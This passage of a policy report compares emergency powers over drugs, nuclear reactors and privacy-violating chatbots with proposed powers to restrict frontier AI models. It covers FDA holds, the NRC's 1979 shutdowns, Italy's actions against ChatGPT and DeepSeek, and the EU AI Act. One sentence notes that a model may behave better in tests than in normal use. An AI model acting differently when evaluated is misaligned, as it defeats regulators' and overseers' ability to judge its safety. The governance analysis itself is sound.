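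This reliance on requests resembles de facto licensing of AI models. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies make more money from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants the regulator to think well of it. That helps the FDA get quick answers, but it may also discourage companies from challenging poorly supported requests. The FDA differs in that it usually makes its concerns public. When Abbott agreed to withdraw its obesity drug Meridia in 2010, the agency announced that a trial had found a higher risk of heart attack and stroke.

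Voluntary action can also be too weak. When Massengill recalled its elixir in 1937, its first telegrams didn't mention that the elixir could kill. The company sent a stronger warning only because the FDA insisted.

The grounds for a clinical hold are public, but the regulation requires the FDA to explain a particular hold only to the company running the trial. Another company with a similar drug may therefore learn of the problem only if the first company announces it. Patients could benefit if the FDA published a short summary of each hold, without trade secrets, and an AI regulator could do the same.

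Removing an approved drug can take a long time if its maker resists. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* reports that the FDA took 207 days to approve Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and two and a half years to withdraw it. Congress responded by giving the agency new authority to withdraw drugs that, like Makena, were approved through a faster route. Such delays are less acceptable when a drug is killing people than when it merely fails to work, which is why a regulator needs a separate emergency procedure.

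Industry also pays for much of the evidence. According to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, an expert panel reviewed 14 studies of the oral decongestant phenylephrine, most of them funded by its manufacturer. Only a few found any benefit, but the panel judged it effective, and it stayed on the market for another 50 years. Once a product is on sale, its maker also has less reason to finish studies that might count against it. Carpenter and Ezell cite research which found that makers of drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies five years later. An AI regulator that let a developer release a model on the promise of later tests could likewise expect tests to go unfinished.

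### Would an FDA for AI work?

Several people want governments to control AI models in the same way. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed scheme for *approval regulation*, which it defines as a system in which a company cannot legally market a product, or sometimes develop it, until a regulator approves it based on safety experiments. The Trump administration has rejected the idea. Its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

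The main argument for requiring approval is that it makes companies produce evidence. A company cannot sell a drug until it has finished the trials, so it has a strong reason to do them properly. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that technology companies lack this incentive because they can treat fines as a regular business expense. Approval would also have changed the situation in June 2026, because officials would have had to accept or reject Fable 5 before customers began to rely on it.

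Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, but they do not rule out an approval system for AI. They argue that drug approval works because regulators can identify the product and the company, know roughly what can go wrong, and can see when a company runs a trial. Frontier AI meets these conditions only partly. Regulators may be able to detect the largest training runs from the computing power they use, but a smaller company that modifies an existing model is much harder to monitor.

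The FDA judges whether a drug is safe under the conditions of use on its label, so a drug with harsh side effects might be acceptable for cancer but not for a headache. A general-purpose model has no comparable label, because the same model can translate a menu or search for flaws in a bank's software. A regulator could instead approve a particular form of release, such as hosted access with filters switched on, and test it for a few named dangers. This would be manageable, but approval would then provide little information about other dangers.

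AI regulation has no agreed *endpoint*, the result that a trial measures, such as deaths or tumour growth. The FDA often accepts a *surrogate endpoint*, which researchers can measure sooner and expect to predict the outcomes patients care about. A score on a hacking benchmark plays a similar role for AI, since nobody can run a trial that counts real cyberattacks. But doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, and there is much less evidence on how a benchmark score relates to actual harm. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a model, unlike a molecule, may behave better in a test than in normal use.

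**Changes after release.** A company must file a new application for a different drug, but it can amend an existing application to add a different strength. An AI regulator would need to draw a similar line, because developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and adjust their filters. If every new filter needed approval, a developer could not quickly block a jailbreak like the one Amazon found, but if developers could make any change without approval, the regulator's test results might soon be out of date.

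Approval would also require a new law. Mark and Scher point out that no US agency has general authority to approve AI models, and that courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it regulates a matter of such economic and political importance. They advise legislators to specify when a developer gains a legal right to its licence, because from then on the Constitution usually entitles the developer to a hearing before the government revokes it.

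Drug regulation developed over most of a century. The 1906 Act gave officials power over products already on sale, the 1938 Act added a safety review before sale, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also learn step by step, starting with reporting duties and better tests. They acknowledge that a catastrophic AI accident might leave no chance to apply its lessons. If such an accident is likely soon, an imperfect approval system may be better than waiting for a good one.

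### Borrowing only the emergency procedure

A government could apply the rules on clinical holds and suspensions to AI models without requiring approval before release. To stop a model, officials would have to cite a ground from a public list, give reasons, and answer the developer's reply by a deadline. This would not require prior agreement on exactly what makes a model safe, because the listed grounds could be as general as the FDA's or those in English food law.

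The drug rules would need shorter deadlines for AI. If the FDA's 30-day limit for a written explanation had applied to the June order, the explanation would have been due on 12 July, 12 days after Lutnick withdrew the order. A hold before a trial usually delays a product that few people are using, so a month may be tolerable. Businesses may already depend on a hosted model, so suspending an approved drug is the closer comparison. The Secretary must state findings in an order suspending a drug, and an AI regulator could do the same on the first day, with any secret evidence in a separate annex for the developer's cleared staff and a judge.

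When the Secretary suspends a drug as an imminent hazard, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the suspension of its generic copies. AI models are rarely exact copies of one another, but a similar rule could make officials explain why they restricted one model but not rivals with the same abilities. Under such a rule, officials would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws. Corcoran's ruling suggests a sensible limit, since he did not require the Secretary to act against every equally dangerous drug at once.

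Copying only the emergency procedure would leave out the evidence that the approval system produces, and emergency powers work better with that evidence. Before suspending phenformin, the Secretary could draw on published studies, a unanimous recommendation from an expert committee, and reports from countries where doctors had stopped using the drug. Officials facing a newly released AI model might have a few days of test results and whatever the developer chose to share. Requiring developers to report test results before release would give officials more evidence, and it would be easier to introduce than full approval. But even without a safety file on the elixir in 1937, the FDA could explain the danger to the public by relying on an outside laboratory and its own inspectors.

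## How does nuclear licensing handle an immediate shutdown?

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may operate a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns of a danger, it therefore already knows who owns each reactor, where it is and how it works.

A company traditionally applies for a construction permit and then an operating licence, but since 1989 it has been able to apply for a single licence covering both. NRC staff review the design and the site, and a committee of outside experts established by the Act advises the commission on hazards. The Act requires a hearing before the NRC licenses a new reactor, even if nobody objects (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors based there check it, and the owner must report certain faults.

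The Atomic Energy Act's basic safety test is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase, and in 1989 the D.C. Circuit let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work out its meaning case by case. The commission has also published many specific requirements, such as General Design Criterion 2, which requires important safety systems to withstand earthquakes and other natural events.

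### From the order to the hearing

The NRC can change, suspend or revoke a licence by issuing an order. The recipient can ordinarily challenge the order before it takes effect. But the commission can make it effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires this, or if the violation was wilful. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the procedure as of July 2026:

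1. The order must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it, and the reasons for making it effective immediately.
2. The licensee has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, unless the order sets a different period. Other people whom the order may harm have the same time to request one.
3. With its answer or earlier, the licensee can ask the presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect because the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
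4. NRC staff must respond to that motion within five days.
5. The presiding officer must decide the motion "expeditiously", but has no fixed deadline.

The licensee must first produce evidence that the order is poorly supported. The NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its urgency. The NRC (2015) clarified this division of the burden when it amended the rule.

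The reactor stays closed while the presiding officer considers the motion, because the officer cannot suspend the order during that time. If the officer upholds the order's immediate effect, that is the agency's final decision on the point, and the licensee can go to court. If the officer sets the immediate effect aside, the ruling does not take effect until the commissioners act on it. A licensee with a good answer can get a quick response from the staff, but may therefore wait much longer to restart.

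The procedure has strong requirements for giving reasons and allows independent review, but it sets no expiry date for an order and provides no compensation for a mistaken one.

The NRC added the motion to set aside in 1992. When the NRC proposed the change, it argued that an accelerated hearing would properly balance private and governmental interests. Owners of the five reactors it ordered shut in 1979 could request a hearing, but they lacked this faster way to challenge the evidence.

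### An arithmetic error in five reactors

In October 1978, engineers at Stone & Webster, which had designed the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, were checking valves that were heavier than planned. They found problems in the stress calculations for the plant's emergency cooling pipes. The plant's owner, Duquesne Light, reported the problems to the NRC on 26 October. Two weeks later it said the report had been wrong, and on 6 December it told the NRC it had completed the corrective action.

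An NRC inspector phoned the plant with questions on four consecutive working days. At a meeting on 8 March 1979, NRC staff finally learned why Stone & Webster's old and new computer programs gave different results.

An earthquake shakes pipes both horizontally and vertically, so a designer has to combine the two loads. The old program added them as positive and negative numbers, which let opposite loads cancel out. For example, if the horizontal load were 100 units and the vertical load −80 (invented figures), the old program would give a total of 20. Newer programs take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 128. A pipe designed for a load of 20 could therefore face more than six times that load.

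Duquesne Light stopped Beaver Valley on 9 March. NRC staff spent the next three days checking designs at Stone & Webster's offices, and on 13 March the NRC issued orders covering Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and both reactors at Surry in Virginia. In the order for Surry 1, Denton (1979), the director of the NRC's reactor office, gave the owner 48 hours to put the reactor into cold shutdown. Staff had already phoned the owner twice about the problem, giving the company a few days' informal warning.

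Denton took six pages to explain the error, how his staff had found it, and why several safety systems might fail together in an earthquake. He cited General Design Criterion 2 and said that to end the shutdown, the owner had to recalculate the loads with a sound program and correct anything that did not meet the engineering code. Denton also sent copies to the county board, the state's utility regulator and a university library.

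The detailed standard was less clear than the order suggests. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* acknowledge that regulators had no specific guidance on combining earthquake loads when they first reviewed these plants, and that design firms used different methods. The NRC published guidance in December 1974 but did not check older plants against it. So the owners had relied on a method that part of the industry accepted at the time. Denton could still act because he had a general public standard and could explain how the error caused the plants to fall below it.

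### How long the reactors stayed closed

The reply to Hart gives the estimated cost of replacement electricity and most of the orders' end dates. A weekly summary by the NRC (1979) helps date the end of the Beaver Valley order.

| Reactor | Order ended or operation allowed | Time under the order | Replacement power per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 24 May 1979 | 72 days | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | By mid-August 1979 | About 5 months | $160,000 |
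| FitzPatrick | 14 August 1979 | 154 days | $330,000 |
| Surry 1 | 22 August 1979 | 162 days | $340,000 |
| Surry 2 | Already closed for steam generator repairs | Not comparable | No estimate |

At those rates, the four closures cost roughly $160 million in 1979 prices.

Maine Yankee's owner found that only two pipe supports needed strengthening. Workers welded stiffeners to the supports' base plates, and NRC staff reviewed the new calculations before Denton ended the order. According to the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause*, nobody had requested a hearing. At Beaver Valley, early results showed that the owner had to modify six supports, add three shock-absorbing restraints, and reinforce at least one pipe connection.

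Some objectors wanted Maine Yankee to stay closed for other reasons, including its evacuation plans. The NRC replied that once the owner had resolved the issues in the order, it would authorise a restart unless another safety concern justified closure on its own. This kept the original order from being used to extract unrelated concessions. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June, because Lutnick's letter set no conditions for ending the restriction.

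It is harder to say whether the closures were worth the cost. Denton told Congress that the annual chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At the higher figure, the chance of one during Maine Yankee's 72-day closure was about one in 5,000. But the NRC later gave Hart less reassuring estimates for Maine Yankee and warned that such figures could vary more than tenfold. The faulty pipes might also have failed in a weaker earthquake. Denton was guarding against an unlikely event that could have led to a major nuclear accident.

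### Explaining the decision to Congress

Stone & Webster's representatives told Congress that the NRC could have chosen milder measures. The NRC (1979) disagreed in a letter to Representative John Dingell. It said that running the reactors at lower power would not have reduced the stress on the pipes, that nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and that extra staff would not have made the pipes stronger.

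Hart asked why the NRC had closed these five reactors within days but let some reactors similar to Three Mile Island keep running after the accident there on 28 March. The NRC answered that a single earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the emergency cooling, whereas another accident like Three Mile Island would require several failures in a particular order. The distinction was reasonable, but one commissioner had reserved judgement, and a later staff review led to the temporary closure of the other reactors of that type.

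About two dozen operating plants had used some version of the faulty method, many of them for only a few pipes. The NRC gave Hart a list showing how extensively each plant had used the method and whether the plant had shut down. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, has also accused it of inconsistency. The group's *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) argues that the commission closed several plants over earthquake problems but let Diablo Canyon in California keep operating with similar ones. Critics can make such comparisons because the NRC publishes its reasons for individual plants.

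Formal hearings can also limit what officials tell legislators. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie told Dingell that commissioners had to be careful when discussing a pending case, because a court might find that they had prejudged it. This mattered less in 1979 because Denton had already given his reasons in the orders.

### Hamaoka and Biblis

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the Japanese and German governments stopped other reactors without relying on a detailed safety case against each plant.

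On 6 May, Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chubu Electric to stop the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo. He said publicly government experts saw an 87% chance of a magnitude-8 earthquake in the region within 30 years. He acknowledged that he had no legal power to order a shutdown. Chubu agreed three days later, and the last running reactor stopped on 14 May.

Kan's request resembled the US government's approach to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, because in both cases the company agreed and there was no formal order for a court to review. Kan was more open about his reasons. But without an order, Chubu had no legal conditions it could meet to end the shutdown. It planned to reopen Hamaoka after building better tsunami defences, but Japan adopted stricter safety rules in 2013, and the reactors have not restarted.

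Germany's government did claim a legal power to close reactors. Days after the disaster, it announced a three-month closure of the country's seven oldest reactors. On 18 March, at the federal government's request, the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to close Biblis A and keep Biblis B closed. The state relied on a provision of Germany's Atomic Energy Act that allows temporary closures in response to dangers or legal violations. RWE obeyed the order and then sued.

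Hesse's higher administrative court ruled for RWE on 27 February 2013 over the closure of its Biblis plant. It held that the state should have heard from RWE before ordering the closure and that the legal conditions for one were not met. The Federal Administrative Court refused permission to appeal that December. Fukushima was a good reason to re-examine German reactors, but it did not by itself prove that Biblis was dangerous.

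The ruling came too late to reopen the plant, because the German parliament had ended the plant's right to produce power in the summer of 2011. RWE claimed about €235 million in damages but gave up the claim in a wider settlement with the government, so no court awarded it compensation for the three months. Another energy company, E.ON, sought about €380 million over its own reactors. A court in Hanover rejected that claim in 2016, partly because E.ON had not challenged the orders when it received them. In Germany, at least, a company that cooperates to preserve goodwill could weaken a later claim for damages.

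### How independent is the NRC now?

The commissioners decide whether a presiding officer's ruling against an immediate shutdown takes effect, so their independence matters. By law, the president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

Trump had already ordered a broad overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 23 May 2025, in Executive Order 14300. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that the order requires the agency to rewrite its regulations with the White House budget office and a Department of Government Efficiency team. The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months and consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. A White House office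 also reviewed the proposed hearing rule to decide whether it was a significant regulation.

Several procedural changes followed:

- In April 2026, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) changed the hearings that the Act requires for new reactors.
- In July, the commission proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, as reported by Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
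- In October, it finished a rule meant to resolve most contested licensing cases in about a year. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), earlier hearings often took years.
- In November, it narrowed the work of its outside safety committee to novel designs and important safety issues. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman supports the change.

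These changes mainly affect licensing. The NRC expected its hearing proposal to have a minimal effect on enforcement cases, and under the July 2026 text, an immediately effective order must still give reasons and offer a hearing. The NRC said independent legal and technical judges would continue to preside over contested licensing hearings. However, its March proposal would require organisations to appear through a lawyer, which could make it harder for a small residents' group to take part.

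Faster hearings do not necessarily make the NRC less independent. Hanson's dismissal and the White House's role in rewriting the rules are more worrying, because a commissioner who fears dismissal may hesitate to close or reopen a reactor against the president's wishes. No shutdown order is publicly known to have changed for this reason, but a good written procedure offers less protection when the people making the final decision are easier to pressure.

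### What could an AI regulator copy?

"Adequate protection" is about as vague as the "unacceptable risk" in Lutnick's June letter. The nuclear orders of 1979 were easier to judge largely because Denton wrote down the evidence, made his reasons public and offered a hearing. Nobody requested a hearing over Maine Yankee, but he had to write an order he could defend at one. A government that copied this procedure for AI would need a legal basis other than an operating licence.

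Denton also turned a general test into a specific task that the owners could complete. An official who restricts a model over a jailbreak could likewise specify the ability the jailbreak unlocks and the test a new filter must pass.

Such a test would be difficult to write well. After the 1979 orders, Brookhaven National Laboratory solved a set of standard pipe problems, and the NRC compared the results with those from the owners' programs. Engineers also had a published code with limits on pipe stress. There is no equivalent code for AI safeguards, and a filter that blocks every known jailbreak may fail against the next one because attackers, unlike earthquakes, search for the weakest point in a model's defences.

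Reactors are also easier to find and control. In April 1979, the NRC asked every operating plant in the country whether it had used the faulty method. A government could similarly question the few companies that host frontier models, but it could not reach every copy of a model whose weights are public.

Because AI lacks engineering codes, a time limit on restrictions is more important for AI than for reactors. A reactor's owner can complete a list of repairs and ask to restart, but an AI developer may never be able to prove that its safeguards will hold. A restriction without an expiry date could therefore last indefinitely.

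## How have other governments acted urgently against AI developers?

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the *Garante*, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users from the service. The authority published its order and then a list of changes OpenAI had to make. ChatGPT returned to Italy 29 days after the order.

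Italy's data protection authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had applied since 2018. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national regulator temporarily or permanently limit data processing, or ban it. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the authority opened an urgent investigation after heavy press coverage of ChatGPT and a recent data breach. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also gave false information about people.

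### Twelve days to a list of conditions

Pasquale Stanzione, the authority's president, signed the order alone. An internal rule let him use the powers of the authority's four-member panel when the panel could not meet in time. According to an unofficial translation, Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, such an order loses effect from the day it was adopted unless the panel ratifies it within 30 days. Il Foglio (2023) also reported the deadline and described the decision as the first of its kind. The panel ratified the order on 8 April. The rule made Stanzione's colleagues share responsibility for his decision, although they were not independent reviewers.

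The authority was less open about why it could not wait. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whose comments appear in a mailing-list post by Benedetto (2023), complained that the order did not give reasons for its extraordinary urgency. The complaint was reasonable, because ChatGPT had been available for four months and most of the problems had existed since its launch.

OpenAI offered to meet the authority on 3 April, and the two sides held a video conference two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including these:

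- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- let people object to that use, and ask it to correct or delete false information about them;
- stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data;
- ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults.

OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for more reliable age checks. Garante Privacy said in a press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), that the case for urgency would end once the company met the first seven conditions.

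OpenAI therefore had a public list of tasks within 12 days, which other chatbot developers could also read. By contrast, the three commitments that ended the US order of June 2026 were too vague for another company to follow. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reported that OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the changes included a form for all European users to keep their chats out of OpenAI's training data.

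### Why a court annulled the later fine

The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, as ABC News reported that December in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal*. It penalised OpenAI for privacy violations, for failing to report the data breach to the authority, and for not running the information campaign ordered in April 2023. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

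OpenAI sued, and on 21 March 2025 Rome's ordinary court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The decision came 37 days after the judge scheduled the hearing on suspension. At that pace, the first decision in a lawsuit over the 2023 block would have come after ChatGPT was already back, though a court might have treated a blocked service as more urgent than an unpaid fine.

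The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* system, a company with a main base in the EU deals mostly with the regulator of the country where that base is. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU base on 15 February 2024, after the Italian authority had opened formal proceedings but before it imposed the fine. The judge held that the Italian authority should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

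The authority argued that it could still punish violations that ended before February 2024. The judge disagreed because regulators would then have to decide whether a violation had ended, which is part of the merits, before knowing which of them could hear the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape* doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when the conduct took place. If that is right, a developer could launch a product in Europe, break the law and avoid a fine by opening an office before any regulator reached a decision. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole union.

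The ruling left the emergency power largely intact. The judge noted that under Article 66 of the GDPR, a national regulator can take urgent provisional measures even when another country's regulator leads the case. Those measures can last up to three months. An Italian regulator could therefore still block a chatbot quickly, but would find it harder to impose a penalty afterwards. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled fine was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

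### DeepSeek in Rome and Seoul

The Italian authority moved faster in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. On 28 January it asked the company what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025)). DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR.

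Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the full panel found that EU law applied because people in Italy could still use DeepSeek's website. It also objected that the privacy policy was available only in English, that DeepSeek kept the data in China, and that the company had no representative in the EU. The order dates the privacy policy 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself, which is a sign of haste.

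DeepSeek had less protection than OpenAI in two respects. The panel imposed a "definitive" limit on processing while its investigation was still under way, so the restriction had no end date. It also did not publish a list of steps that would restore the service. This was partly DeepSeek's own doing, because it denied that the law applied to it, which left little to negotiate.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began asking similar questions in late January. It found that DeepSeek was sending user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025) reports that the commission recommended a suspension rather than ordering one, and that DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February. The commission announced the withdrawal and gave its reasons two days later.

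The pause applied only to new downloads. DeepSeek already had an estimated 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). They could keep using the app, and anyone could still use DeepSeek through a web browser, though an official advised existing users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. This greatly reduced the disruption but gave existing users little protection.

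The commission published its findings in April. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the recommendations would have the same status as a formal correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within 10 days, and the company would have 60 days to report on its progress. Korean law can thus make a voluntary commitment binding. The US government had no comparable public procedure when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

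According to Asia Business Daily, an official told reporters that DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations. DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April, after 72 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company had accepted only some of the recommendations, revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version.

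### The privacy cases under the five tests

| Test | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy | DeepSeek in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard | Yes, the GDPR | Yes, the GDPR | Yes, the Personal Information Protection Act |
| Reasons | Published, but not for the urgency | Published | Given at a press briefing |
| Time limit | 30 days unless the panel ratified the order, then none | None | None, but the company could end the pause by making changes |
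| Independent review | Appeal to an ordinary court | Appeal to an ordinary court | No order to challenge during the pause |
| Remedy for error | A court could annul the order | A court could annul the order | The company could withdraw its consent |

The GDPR gave OpenAI less guidance than the table suggests. It does not mention language models, and in March 2023 developers could reasonably disagree about whether it let them train on personal data from the web. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, did not adopt a general opinion on AI models until December 2024. Italy therefore acted under a general standard before regulators had agreed on the details, but this was still much better than acting without a standard.

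These cases are only a partial guide to emergencies involving dangerous capabilities. All three regulators relied on existing privacy law, and none was responding to a newly discovered ability such as finding flaws in software. An official can easily check whether a website has a privacy notice, but needs skilled testers to find out whether a filter stops a determined hacker. The regulators could also publish their reasons safely, because attackers gain nothing from learning that ChatGPT has no age check. The Italian ratification deadline would still work in a secret case, because a panel can meet in private.

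### What the European Commission can do about a dangerous model

The EU's *AI Act* of 2024 regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to document how they built new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

If a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

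The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and report their reasoning to the *AI Office*, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

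A developer can therefore learn from public texts what it must test and report. But it sets its own risk limits, subject to the Commission's scrutiny, so neither the Act nor the code specifies when the Commission would take a model off the market.

Four articles of the Act cover enforcement:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, with help from independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
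3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights, which it borrows from an EU law on product safety checks.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can suspend or annul them. The courts can also award damages, but only for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, so an honest mistake might go uncompensated. The Act sets no maximum length for a restriction.

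Under the Act, the Commission could begin using these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. In November 2025 it proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, but the proposal did not postpone the powers in Articles 91 to 94. On 12 June 2026, the Commission would have had to wait seven weeks to restrict Fable 5 under the Act.

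As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted or recalled a model under Article 93. Outsiders are less likely to know about requests for information, because the Act does not require the Commission to announce them.

### Could the EU act within hours?

Ordinarily, the Commission would request documents, evaluate the model, talk to the developer and then decide. That could easily take months. The product safety law that Article 94 refers to also gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it.

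The same law lets an authority act first in urgent cases, when a danger to health, safety or another public interest makes it impossible to wait for the company's response. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Its decision must also state the exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal.

The need for evidence is a greater obstacle to acting quickly. Before requiring a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not expressly attach this condition to withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue from this plain wording that it may withdraw a model without an evaluation. A developer would answer, more sensibly, that legislators cannot have meant to demand less evidence for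 the harsher measure.

Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the AI Act has no separate procedure for interim measures against these models. So the Commission could probably act within hours only if its staff had already tested the model and prepared a decision. If an unexpected danger emerged on a Friday afternoon, the Commission would probably need more than a few days to act. The developer might well agree to a request sooner, but its cooperation would be voluntary.

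The Act provides a more orderly way to raise the alarm than Jassy's conversation with the US Treasury Secretary. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, and must give its reasons. Those reasons would give a court a written record to examine, even if the Commission acted on the alert the same day.

### The United Kingdom

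Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as controlling AI deployment or reporting incidents. They looked at preparedness more broadly, so the figure does not show how many countries have a legal power to stop a model.

The UK has no law that specifically lets ministers withdraw a model because of what it can do. Its AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading government testing bodies, depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to take a model offline.

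Other laws might help in some cases. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the privacy regulator can order a company to stop using personal data. In an urgent case it can require compliance after 24 hours, but it must explain why the case is urgent. Blengino said the Italian authority had failed to give such an explanation. This power would not help against a model that found software flaws without breaking privacy law.

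In a grave emergency, UK ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These regulations expire after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers would have to show that an emergency was happening or about to happen and that they urgently needed the new rules. A flaw in a model's filters might not qualify. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

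On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

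This order is defensible because most frontier developers are based abroad, so a British ban could cut off users in Britain without stopping the model elsewhere. Shared principles might also make it easier for governments to act together. But an international declaration would not give British ministers the power to restrict a model or give its developer a right of appeal. Parliament would still have to pass a law to do either.

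## What emergency powers over AI have been proposed, and would they close the gap?

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 returned, would give a cabinet secretary explicit power to stop an AI model in an emergency. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would narrow the accountability gap considerably, but an order as short as the June one could still end without a court reviewing it.

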